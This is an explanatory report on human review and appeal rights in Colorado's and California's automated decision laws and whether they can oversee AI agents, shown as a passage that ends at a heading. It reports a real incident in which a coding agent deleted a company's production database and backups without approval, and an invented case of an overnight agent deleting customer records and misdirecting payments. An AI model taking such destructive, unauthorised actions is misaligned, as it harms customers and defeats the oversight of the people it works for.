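# Human review and appeal rights in US state automated decision laws, and whether they can oversee AI agents

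## Automated decisions, AI agents and the points at which a human can step in

Companies in the United States use software to help decide who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or a place at a college. A right to human review lets a person who loses out ask a human to look at the decision again. Colorado and California have each put a version of this right into law, with duties that start to apply on 1 January 2027. In Colorado, a person can ask for a human to review and reconsider a decision that went against them. In California, a business must either let people opt out of the software or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

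Both versions fit the familiar kind of software that takes in facts about a person and produces a score. Companies have since begun to use AI agents, which carry out a whole task and take actions along the way. A landlord's agent can send the letter as well as calculate the score. People disagree about whether human review afterwards can keep such systems in check, and much of the disagreement is about how the software works and when a person can intervene.

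### From a score to a decision

A landlord might buy a tool to screen rental applicants. The tool uses an applicant's income, credit history and past addresses to compute a score from 0 to 100. The landlord has set a rule that anyone who scores below 60 is refused, and a clerk sends the refusal letter. The tool produces one output about one person, and that output doesn't affect the applicant until the clerk acts on it.

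Lawyers call such a tool automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which Colorado and California define differently. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (the 2026 Colorado Act), signed in May 2026, covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a prediction, ranking or score, that is used "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The screening tool therefore meets the Colorado definition even with a clerk involved, although the duties to applicants arise only if the score has a real effect on the outcome. The rules that California's privacy regulator issued under the California Consumer Privacy Act (the California regulations) are narrower. They cover software only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, as *A view from DC* explains (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). The tool would fall outside the California regulations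 if the clerk understands the score, weighs it with the other information and has authority to depart from it.

The landlord in this example is the deployer, the business that uses the software to make decisions about people. The developer is the firm that built and sold the tool. A landlord who writes a screening tool purely for internal use is still only a deployer under the 2026 Colorado Act. Colorado's duty to offer human review falls on the deployer, so the applicant takes her request to the landlord, not the software firm.

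Colorado's statute covers only "consequential decisions" and California's regulations only "significant decisions"; this report uses "covered decisions" for both. Both states include decisions about financial services, housing, education, employment and health care, and Colorado also includes insurance and essential government services. In Colorado, a person has a right to review only after an adverse outcome, meaning a covered decision that denies them something, ends it or leaves them with materially worse access or terms.

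### What an AI agent adds

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent in *Trustworthy agents in practice* as an AI model that "directs its own processes and tool use" to accomplish a task. The agent plans, acts, takes in the result, adjusts the plan and repeats this loop until the task is finished or it needs a human. In Anthropic's example, an employee asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip but doesn't specify the steps. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks an expense category and files the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may pause and ask whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again.

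Anthropic divides an agent into four parts. The model does the reasoning. The "harness" is a set of instructions and limits, such as a rule never to submit expenses without confirmation. Tools, such as email or accounting software, let the agent act, and the environment determines which files and systems it can reach. A business that buys an agent usually has little influence over the model but considerable influence over the other three parts, and most opportunities for a human to intervene depend on how the business sets those up.

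Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents, using four tests instead of choosing among the competing definitions. A system had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into smaller ones, change things in the world through tools, and handle loosely worded or unfamiliar tasks. In practice, they looked for at least three tool calls in a row without a human, and for the ability to write to a computer as well as read from it. The definitions overlap enough to say, for most purposes, that an AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as email, payments or databases, without a human choosing each step.

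With the screening tool, a clerk could check a single score against the application form. An agent's steps build on one another, so a file misread at the second step can lead to a low score at the fifth and a letter at the ninth, and the recipient sees only the letter. There may also no longer be a clerk to check the result. Staufer and colleagues point out that chatbots often cause harm only when a user acts on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. An agent may also finish a fast run of actions before anyone knows that something needs checking.

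### What companies use agents for

The best evidence on working agents shows that they operate under fairly close human control. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025, keeping the answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. The most common fields were technology, finance and banking, and corporate services. One agent helped clinicians obtain insurance approval by looking up the coverage, reviewing the medical necessity and identifying the risks, in a fixed order. Another did human-resources work previously done by a mixture of staff and older software. Sixty-eight percent of the deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47 percent ran for fewer than five. Teams whose agents dealt with outside customers described fixed sequences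 of actions and mandatory human approval at critical steps.

Pan and colleagues recruited participants largely through conferences, an online course and their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as estimates for the whole industry. Teams willing to talk to researchers about reliability may well be more careful than others.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts actions instead of systems. It sampled about a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message, by agents built on Claude. Software engineering accounted for nearly half, and no other field for more than a few percent. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the calls, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. These figures offer limited reassurance because Claude itself did the classifying, the sample covered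 one company's customers, and an agent that edits a file forty times counts forty times while one that sends a single refusal counts once. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and many covered decisions reach the person concerned by email.

Both studies also predate most of 2026, and agents' runs were already getting longer. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists more automated decision-making among the risks it expects from agents, and says the companies using them remain responsible for complying with data protection law.

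In property management, the degree of human control over AI agents can vary widely. RealPage's *Best Use Cases for AI in Property Management in 2026* describes an agent that supports lease renewals and prepares notices while property staff "remain in control of decision-making". *Best Agentic AI Property Management Software Compared*, from its competitor AppFolio, describes agents that draft lease renewals, answer residents' messages and complete daily workflows "without human intervention". Both are sales material, so they show what landlords can buy but not which functions landlords switch on.

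### Before, during, instead and afterwards

A human can step in before an action takes effect. Under a prior approval requirement, the agent prepares the letter or payment and then waits for someone to approve it. Anthropic lets users set each kind of action to run freely, need approval or stay blocked, so an agent might read a calendar without asking but need approval to send an invitation. Repeated requests become tiresome during long tasks, and Anthropic concedes that users sometimes tune them out. Its alternative is to have the user approve a whole plan at the start, which takes less attention but means approving steps before anyone knows their details.

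A person can next intervene while the agent is running, by watching it and stopping it. Anthropic's data suggest that users move from approving actions toward this kind of supervision as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5 percent of turns to around 9 percent. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible for programmers at their own screens, but about a sixth of the interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors users missed. Monitoring also requires a working way to stop the agent, and the ICO considers systems without one poorly designed.

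The business controls both prior approval and monitoring, so the tenant, borrower or job applicant can't use either to intervene. An opt-out lets them intervene by having the decision made without ADMT. It works only if they know about the software in advance and the business keeps another way of deciding.

Review or appeal comes last, after the decision is made. Someone with the power to change the decision reconsiders it, usually because the affected person asked. The new Colorado right applies at this point, and a California business may offer an appeal instead of an opt-out. A review can correct a mistake that everyone missed earlier, but the decision stands in the meantime unless a stay suspends its effect until the review is over.

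### Two cases

Two invented cases show how different an agent's work can be.

In case A, a landlord with several hundred apartments has an AI agent handle next year's lease renewals. The agent reads each tenant's file, including payment records, complaints and messages to the office. It scores the tenants, then writes and emails a non-renewal notice to each one below a cut-off. Nobody on the landlord's staff reads the notices before they are sent. One tenant receives a notice because her file contains somebody else's late payments.

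In case B, a company leaves an operations agent in charge of its computer systems overnight. The billing records stop matching the customer database, and the agent tries to fix the fault. It deletes customer records that it has classed as duplicates, then sends payments to accounts that it calculates the company owes. In the morning, an engineer discovers that some of the deleted records belonged to real customers and some of the payments went to the wrong people.

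The tenant in case A has a letter about her home from a landlord she can identify. A customer in case B may not learn for weeks that anything has happened, and nobody at the company set out to make a decision about that customer.

Case B closely resembles a real incident, though that one involved no payments. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, erased the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task and wiped the data to "fix" an issue, without human approval. The OECD's incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, adds that the backups were also deleted and that customers lost reservations and records.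 The outage lasted more than 30 hours. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, said the agent had no permission to delete the data and blamed AI firms for connecting agents to live systems without checking that the connections were safe. The deletion took nine seconds, which is too short for a person watching the screen to understand what is happening and stop it.

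### How the two regimes reached January 2027

Colorado has passed two laws on this subject, and their names are easy to confuse. The 2024 Colorado Act, Senate Bill 24-205, was known as the "Colorado AI Act" and never took effect. Practitioners call its replacement, the 2026 Colorado Act, the "ADMT Act", but the Colorado Attorney General also uses that name for the 2024 bill in *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a pending legal challenge by the AI developer x.AI might delay the new law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave its start date as 1 January 2027.

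- May 2024: Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signs the 2024 Colorado Act.
- September 2025: California's Office of Administrative Law approves the California regulations, as the California Privacy Protection Agency, in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), announces on the 23rd.
- May 2026: Polis signs the 2026 Colorado Act on the 14th, repealing and replacing the 2024 Colorado Act.
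- August and October 2026: the Colorado Attorney General files draft rules on 11 August and issues an interim draft on 6 October, the date given by Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.
- 1 January 2027: the 2026 Colorado Act and the ADMT duties in the California regulations begin to apply.

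## Colorado: from a right to appeal to a right to human review

The 2024 Colorado Act was mainly a law against discrimination by AI systems, and only one clause dealt with the right to appeal. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205*, a system was "high-risk" if it made a covered decision or was a substantial factor in one. When such a decision went against someone, the deployer had to let that person appeal, with human review "if technically feasible". The deployer did not have to offer an appeal that was not in the person's best interest, such as when delay might put their life or safety at risk.

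The feasibility condition applied only to human review. If human review wasn't technically feasible, the deployer still had to offer an appeal, and nothing in the text prevented software from deciding it. The 2024 Act also didn't define "human review" or specify what the reviewer had to read, what training they needed or whether they could change the result.

### The duties around the 2024 appeal

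Before the decision, the deployer had to tell the person that it was using a high-risk system and what the system was for. After an adverse decision, it had to tell them the principal reasons, how much the system had contributed, and the type and source of the data, and give them a chance to correct errors.

The central duty was to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact on grounds such as race, age or disability. A deployer had to run a risk management program that was reasonable in light of recognized standards, such as the AI framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification to the system. The assessment had to cover the discrimination risks, the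 data and outputs, and the monitoring and oversight after launch. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to report it to the attorney general. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees could skip the program and the assessments if they met certain conditions, but still had to offer the appeal.

These duties would have applied whether or not anyone complained. In case A, a landlord with 50 or more employees would have had to record how it oversaw the renewal agent. The assessment might still have missed the error, because it was meant to find discrimination rather than mistakes such as a stranger's late payments in a file.

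### The 2026 Act, step by step

Suppose the landlord in case A rents out apartments in Colorado, and the agent's score influences the renewal decision enough for the 2026 Colorado Act to apply. Before using the software, the landlord must give clear notice that it uses ADMT for such decisions and explain how to find out more. The Act allows the landlord to post a prominent public notice, such as a link near where the transaction happens, instead of writing to each tenant. A tenant could easily renew for years without reading the notice.

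She has further rights only if the outcome is adverse, and a non-renewal should count as adverse. Worse terms count only if they are materially less favorable than those offered to people in a similar situation and are likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access. A small rent increase probably wouldn't qualify.

The landlord must then send her, within 30 days of the decision, a plain-language description of it and of the software's role. The landlord must also explain her rights and give her a simple way to request more information, including the software's name, version and developer and the categories and sources of the personal data. The landlord has to pass on only the technical details it has received from the developer, and it may withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so. The statute no longer requires the landlord to give the "principal reason or reasons" for the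 decision, so she could learn that a scoring tool influenced the result without learning that late payments were the problem.

If she asks, the landlord must tell her how to obtain her personal data and correct factual errors in it, so she can have the stranger's late payments removed. But the Act doesn't require anyone to correct opinions, predictions or scores, so a corrected file doesn't by itself produce a new score or a new lease. For either, she needs to request "meaningful human review and reconsideration" of the decision, which is available "to the extent commercially reasonable".

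Unlike its predecessor, the 2026 Act defines the review. It has five elements:

- **Authority.** The deployer designates an individual who can approve, modify or override the decision.
- **Evidence.** The reviewer considers the relevant primary evidence that is available, which in this case would include the payment records themselves as well as the score.
- **Training.** The reviewer has training in how to conduct the review.
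- **Independence from the output.** The reviewer does not default to what the system produced.
- **Information.** The reviewer can find out enough to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of inputs and the principal factors behind it. The deployer need not disclose source code, model weights or other trade secrets for this purpose.

The last element depends partly on the developer, who must tell deployers about the software's known limitations and give them instructions for monitoring and human review. The fourth element is the hardest for an outsider to check, because a reviewer who upholds nearly every decision may be deferring to the software or reviewing decisions that are mostly correct.

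The statute lacks several ordinary features of an appeal. It doesn't require a reviewer who had no part in the original decision, and it sets no deadline for finishing the review. It also doesn't provide for a stay, so the tenant's non-renewal remains in effect while she waits. The Act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 that clarify the review right.

### Technically feasible and commercially reasonable

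The signed text of Colorado's 2024 AI Act included a right to human review, though on different terms from the law that replaced it. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, by Levi and Ghaemmaghami of the law firm Skadden, incorrectly says that the 2024 Act didn't include this right.

Technical feasibility depends on whether a human can do the review. For most covered decisions a human plainly can, because a person can reread a rental file or a job application even if nobody can explain every calculation inside the model. Commercial reasonableness also takes cost into account. Neither statute defines its own limit, but the difference between the two becomes clear when there are many decisions to review.

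If an employer's software rejects 50,000 applicants in a year, 5 percent of them ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour, the employer needs 1,250 hours of staff time, or about 31 working weeks for one employee. Those reviews are technically feasible, so the 2024 Act would have required them. Under the 2026 Act, the employer can argue that some or all of them cost too much. The landlord in case A would have a much weaker argument, since reviewing a few dozen non-renewals would take one employee a few days.

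AI agents may make the cost argument more common. They make decisions cheaper but do little to reduce the cost of having a trained person reconsider them, so review looks more expensive by comparison as a business automates more. The attorney general could reply that a business that has saved thousands of hours of staff time can spend some of them on reviews. The statute doesn't specify which comparison to use.

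A deployer that met the 2024 limit still had to offer some kind of appeal, while one that meets the 2026 limit may owe no reconsideration at all, although the words "to the extent" suggest that it should provide as much as it reasonably can. But the 2026 Act also drops the best-interest exception and requires any review to meet a substantive definition. Reviews under the new law should therefore be better, but fewer people can be sure of getting one.

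### What disappeared

The 2026 Act drops the duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, along with the required risk management program, impact assessment and annual check for discrimination. Companies no longer have to report discrimination to the attorney general or publish a summary of their high-risk systems on their websites. The Act also removes legal services from the list of covered decisions.

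A developer or deployer can still face a discrimination claim under Colorado's existing laws over a decision that ADMT influenced, and the 2026 Act directs courts to divide fault between them according to their relative responsibility. The Act also voids contract terms that would shift one company's liability for its own discrimination onto the other, with an exception that protects developers whose customers used the software in unintended ways.

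The change moves much of the oversight from before a decision to after it. A deployer no longer has to examine its system in advance, so the affected person's request may prompt the first close look at what the system did.

### Who is exempt

Some of the largest users of decision software fall partly or wholly outside the 2026 Act. Insurers covered by Colorado's separate statute on algorithms and unfair discrimination count as complying with it when they act as insurers, but not when they hire staff. Most health-care providers and health plans subject to the federal health privacy law HIPAA are exempt except in employment decisions. However, a hospital that uses ADMT to decide who qualifies for financial assistance must still tell patients how to request human review, "where applicable". The Act also exempts medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees.

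Schools subject to the federal student privacy law can use their existing complaint and appeal procedures if these offer a reasonable way to request correction and reconsideration. Lenders can rely on the notices that federal credit law requires if those notices also contain the information Colorado requires. This provision covers only the notices, so a borrower can still request a human review. Banks and credit unions under equivalent supervision no longer have the broader exemption that the 2024 Act offered them.

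The definition of a covered decision excludes activities such as advertising, content moderation, routine scheduling, cybersecurity and fraud prevention. The Act has no exemption for small businesses. It also protects more people than its predecessor, which covered only Colorado residents. For example, an out-of-state applicant for an apartment in Denver is now covered.

### Records and enforcement

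For at least three years after each covered decision, a deployer must keep enough records to demonstrate that it complied. The Colorado General Assembly gives version identifiers and change logs as examples but doesn't expressly require a log of each step an agent took. This could limit a review, because the reviewer only has to consider primary evidence that is "available". If a business saved the final score but not the documents the agent read, the reviewer would have little evidence to consider.

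Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. A violation is a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, and Levi and Ghaemmaghami put the penalties at up to $20,000 per violation. The 2026 Act creates no private right to sue, and neither did the 2024 Act. A tenant whose landlord ignores her request for review can complain to the attorney general, or sue under another law if she has a claim, but she can't ask a court to order the review under the 2026 Act.

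If a violation can be cured, the attorney general must notify the business and give it 60 days to fix the problem before suing. The attorney general can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, and the cure provision expires on 1 January 2030. A landlord that ignored one request for review could therefore avoid a penalty by holding the review after the notice arrives, but the tenant may have moved out by then.

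The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming the Act would take up two-fifths of one full-time job. That is enough for very few investigations unless the office moves staff from other work. The office will also soon have a new attorney general. Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold* reports that Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, won the November election to succeed Phil Weiser.

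### Why Colorado replaced the law

Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Governor Polis and the technology industry had called for changes to the 2024 Act ever since he signed it, because they worried about its effect on innovation. Critics also thought its duties were unworkable and especially burdensome for smaller companies. The start date moved from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In March 2026 Polis released a framework that removed the requirements for bias audits and detailed mitigation plans and focused on notices to consumers. His office said that both industry and consumer advocates broadly supported it.

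In December 2025 President Trump also signed an executive order that singled out the Colorado law and told the US attorney general to set up a task force against state AI laws. The Justice Department memo that created it made challenging such laws the task force's "sole responsibility". The Commerce Department was also due to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

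Levi and Ghaemmaghami think Colorado likely repealed its earlier law in response to industry opposition, federal pressure and a lawsuit filed in April. The lawsuit probably had the least influence on the content of the new law, because Polis had published his framework before anyone sued. It may have helped hurry the legislature, which at the end of April had two weeks left in its session and no bill formally introduced.

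### The xAI lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued Weiser in federal court to stop him from enforcing the 2024 Act. xAI (2026) argued that the law restricted developers' speech and made them conform to a "State-enforced orthodoxy" on controversial topics. The company also brought claims under the Constitution's commerce, due process and equal protection clauses.

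The United States joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, the first time it had challenged a state AI law in court. The Justice Department alleged that Colorado violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. The 2024 Act did exempt the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity. These arguments were mainly aimed at the Act's discrimination duties rather than the right to appeal.

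Colorado did not push for immediate enforcement. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, described Weiser as already skeptical of the law. All the parties asked the court to pause the case, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on 27 April.

### Whether the attorney general can enforce the 2026 Act

Accounts of that pause differ, but the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces the order. It bars Weiser from beginning enforcement or an investigation over violations of the 2024 Act "or any legislation replacing or amending SB24-205 enacted during this legislative session". The legislature passed the 2026 Act in that session, so the order appears to cover it. The order protects every business, not just xAI, for any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a motion for a preliminary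 injunction. xAI has not yet filed that motion.

The deadline for that motion is less clear. The order gives xAI 28 days from "final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation" that replaces or amends it. The more natural reading is that the 28 days start when the attorney general adopts final rules for the replacement law. HR Dive (2026) instead read this as 28 days from either new rules or a new law, and Bloomberg Government read it similarly. On that reading, the deadline passed on 11 June, four weeks after Polis signed the 2026 Act. But the docket, last updated on 16 November, shows no motion and no complaint from the court or the other parties about a missed deadline.

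Those rules were still proposals in late October, when business groups pressed Weiser to revise them and objected to the short time for compliance, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. If he adopts them at the end of December, xAI will have until late January to file, and the pause will last until two weeks after the court rules.

The 2026 Act still applies from 1 January 2027, because the court order suspends enforcement but not the law itself. The statute doesn't make the start date conditional on the rules being finished, although Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe it that way. A landlord will owe the tenant her notice and review from the first day. If the landlord refuses, the only official who could penalize it can't do so for now and, under the order's wording, can't later penalize violations from the protected period. The order doesn't cover what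 happens if xAI never files, so someone would probably then have to ask the court to lift it.

### Federal pressure since the repeal

The repeal removed most of what xAI and the Justice Department had challenged. A duty to let a human reconsider a decision doesn't require a company to adjust its results by race or sex, so the equal protection argument has little basis under the new law. A claim that the required notices compel speech would be easier to adapt. By 16 November, neither plaintiff had filed an amended complaint against the new law.

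The federal campaign has continued elsewhere. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade either the courts or Congress. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* links the Colorado intervention to a national legislative framework that the administration published in March 2026. In July 2026, Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* described a federal proposal that still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had repealed two months earlier.

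In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused an injunction on 4 September mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed before suing and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed. The objection about delay would carry less weight in Colorado, where xAI sued before the 2024 Act took effect and the court set the timetable for the next motion.

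## What Colorado's rules would require of a human review

The 2026 Colorado Act gives people a right to human review but doesn't require an independent reviewer, a deadline or a stay. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law, which the attorney general runs, proposed rules that required all three, but the reviewer had to be independent only "whenever feasible" and the stay was required only "where possible". The Department has since revised and adopted the rules.

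### Where the rules stand

The Colorado Department of Law took informal comments until 13 July and filed its first draft on 11 August. The Attorney General had promised a revision by 23 September, but the interim draft came out on 6 October. Businesses and advocates had less than three weeks to study it before the public hearing, which the Department's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) had set for 26 October.

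*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, reports that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November but that they are not yet final. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) adds that the rules expressly count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services. The August definition listed neither, although an August example already treated a bank's decision to send credit card debt to collections as a covered decision.

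At least three parts of the August draft's review rule (numbered 7.7 in that draft and 8.7 in October) are in the adopted text: ADMT may not assist the reviewer, and the deployer must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days. The rest of the August rule explains how the attorney general meant the review to work, but two revisions followed, so a business should check the August wording against the adopted rule before relying on it. The August factors for deciding when a review is commercially reasonable probably survived in some form, since a legal analysis that Staney links to describes a "commercial reasonableness roadmap" for human review.

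The adoption may also have started the 28-day period in which xAI can ask for a preliminary injunction in its lawsuit. If 19 November counts as "final adoption" under the court's order, the deadline is 17 December. If the period starts only when the rules become final, the deadline is later.

### Which decisions qualify

A person can request a review only if the software materially influenced the decision. The adopted rules, as Staney quotes them, presume that it did when the software produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. An employer that denies material influence because a recruiter made the final choice must therefore prove that the software did not materially influence the decision.

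In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review. If the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list, the employer has no such evidence. Relevant evidence includes whether the manager had the time, expertise and authority to reach an independent view, and whether the employer departed from the software's suggestions.

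The US Chamber of Commerce had objected to the interim version, in which the presumption applied when the output was "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw, who wrote the Chamber's comments, argued that this confuses correlation with causation, because it covers cases where a trained reviewer reaches the same conclusion independently. The logic is correct, but the employer knows how its manager decided and the rejected candidate doesn't, so it makes sense for the employer to produce the evidence. The adopted wording appears to drop consistency as a condition and make inconsistency a way to rebut the presumption. If so, the presumption now covers more decisions than it did in the interim version.

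The interim draft also let a deployer rebut the presumption by showing that it had consistently applied a "hard cut-off". The effect depends on what the cut-off measures. A clinic that rejects every applicant without a nursing license is applying a rule that people set, and software that sorts the applications adds little. The landlord in case A also applied a cut-off consistently, but to a score that the agent had computed. If that were enough to rebut the presumption, the tenant would lose her right to review because the landlord had always followed the software. The Chamber wanted to go further and exclude all tools that apply preset thresholds.

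When an AI agent decides alone whether to accept a tenant, it is easier to tell whether the automated output influenced the decision. Nobody on the landlord's staff looked at the tenant's score, so the landlord can't credit the decision to anyone's independent judgment.

### Reasons, data and corrections

The tenant needs to know what went wrong before she can ask for a useful review. The statute doesn't require the landlord to give reasons, but the August draft in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* restored that duty. Under the draft, a deployer such as the landlord had to give specific principal reasons, such as "credit score and length of employment" rather than "internal standards or policies." If one of the reasons was a score, the deployer had to disclose the score and identify the personal data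 behind it.

A deployer that couldn't explain how the software influenced the decision would break the rule. A landlord whose agent reads hundreds of files and saves only the final scores could have trouble complying.

Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, was still asking for reasons specific to each decision on 24 October, in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. This suggests the interim draft hadn't settled the matter. Thornhill argues that an affected person must be able to identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it, and that an invitation to appeal isn't enough.

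The August draft made corrections easier to obtain. If the landlord got the data from someone other than the tenant and had no documents to support it, the tenant's word that it was wrong was enough. She could then ask for reconsideration, and the landlord had to repeat the decision process with the correct data and send her the result. The draft didn't require a human to do this, so the agent could presumably score her again.

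The interim draft required deployers to name each source of personal data, including individual data brokers, and to provide the score on request. If another company held relevant data, the deployer had 15 days to identify that company and explain how the person could exercise their rights there. The Chamber said that businesses with many vendors could not feasibly trace data in this detail. It wanted deployers to disclose only categories of sources, and it warned that people could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer a credit or fraud model.

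The warning about fraud is somewhat persuasive for a bank, but much less so for a landlord scoring its own tenants. Categories would also do little to help the tenant in case A. If the landlord tells her only that the late payments came from a "consumer reporting agency", she won't know which company mixed up her file, and the same error could reappear in her next rental application.

### Who conducts the review

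The August draft required that, whenever feasible, the reviewer be someone who had not made the original decision and was not a subordinate of the person who had. This makes sense when a human made the decision. In case A, no human did, so the property manager who chose the cut-off and switched on the agent could qualify as independent. A rule written for agents would also need to exclude the people who configured them from reviewing their decisions.

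The reviewer's understanding of the subject had to match the seriousness of the outcome. Someone reviewing a refused mortgage would need to know more than someone reviewing a refused store card. The required training covered accuracy and objectivity, the information the software considers, and enough of the subject to recognize when further evidence would be worth examining.

The draft also prohibited upper management from steering the reviewer and required protection from retaliation. A monthly limit on reversals would plainly be steering, but it would be harder to detect whether a reviewer was influenced by knowing that each reversal costs the company money.

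The ban on assistance from ADMT prevents a business from answering a complaint about one AI system with the opinion of another. It also slows reviews. An agent may leave a long log of files opened, messages read and intermediate conclusions, and a reviewer who can't have software summarize or assess it must read it all or leave parts unread. The ban is also hard to reconcile with the draft's provision for correcting faulty software and rerunning the decision. The sensible reading is that a reviewer may examine and test the software but can't use it to help judge whether the outcome was right.

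Crenshaw contends that the statute requires only a trained individual with authority to override the decision, and that the October version of the review rule was more prescriptive. Crenshaw's summary leaves out the statute's requirements on evidence and independence from the output, which the rules on training and subject knowledge reasonably spell out. An objection to the independence rule or the stay would be stronger, because the statute mentions neither and the attorney general's task is to "clarify and implement" the right.

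### Checking the software or weighing the evidence

The August draft defined a meaningful review as one that could change the adverse outcome. The reviewer had to read the person's request, consider their circumstances, and decide what kind of review could change that outcome.

Under the draft rules, if a person's request indicated a malfunction, such as a glitch, a transcription error or a wrong setting, the reviewer could have the software corrected and the decision rerun. If the software was the wrong tool for the decision, lacked important information or was applied to an unusual case, the reviewer would probably have to weigh additional evidence from the person.

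Suppose a property company uses software to predict which low-income tenants will pay their rent, based on two years of payments and rental agreement violations. The company declines to renew one tenant's lease. She requests her data and finds that it omits investigations that cleared her of some of the violations. Checking the software would not correct this, because it would still lack the results of those investigations, so the reviewer must consider the evidence she sends.

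The same company declines to renew the lease of a tenant who has no violations and has always paid in full and on time. Her data are accurate, so she has nothing to correct. The reviewer knows how the software is supposed to work and suspects that it failed, which calls for an audit. If the audit finds a fault, the company can fix the software and repeat the decision. If the company can't fix it, a person must examine her evidence afresh. The example doesn't cover an audit that finds nothing wrong.

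A shopper applies for a store's credit card at the checkout, and software rejects the application. A human reviewer finds that the software worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the card's minimum. The reviewer then confirms the refusal without substantively examining the underlying evidence.

The result in the store card example is reasonable, since the store correctly applied the minimum score it chose, and a longer review of each refusal would use staff time without changing many results. But under this example, a "meaningful human review" can be just a quality check on the software. The shopper can find out whether the store followed its policy, but she can't make anyone consider whether the policy should apply to someone in her position.

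It also fits poorly with the statute, which requires the reviewer to consider relevant primary evidence if available. The attorney general could answer that the credit score was the only relevant evidence, since nothing else affected eligibility. That answer works for a single fixed threshold, but less well for a score that combines many facts about a person, because a reviewer could reasonably disagree with how the software weighed them.

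Suppose the audit finds that the software worked exactly as its designers intended, but that the design gives poor results for a few tenants like the one with the perfect record. The company could cite the store card example and end its review there. If she wrote only "please reconsider," she might get no more than a systems check. She would have a better chance if she argued that her circumstances were atypical, because the draft said that such a request would likely call for a review of her evidence.

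In case A, the agent accurately read a file that contained a stranger's late payments. Someone checking the agent might well conclude that it had worked properly. The tenant needs the landlord to correct the file and reconsider the decision, so she should request her data before she argues about the software.

An agent can also make "functioned properly" hard to define. A reviewer can check whether a credit score meets a minimum. But if a landlord tells an agent to assess which tenants are "reliable", the agent has to decide how much a noise complaint matters compared with a late payment. The reviewer has no exact specification to check that decision against, so an audit could easily turn into a judgment about whether the result seems reasonable, and it would then be simpler to look at the tenant's evidence.

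### When a business can refuse

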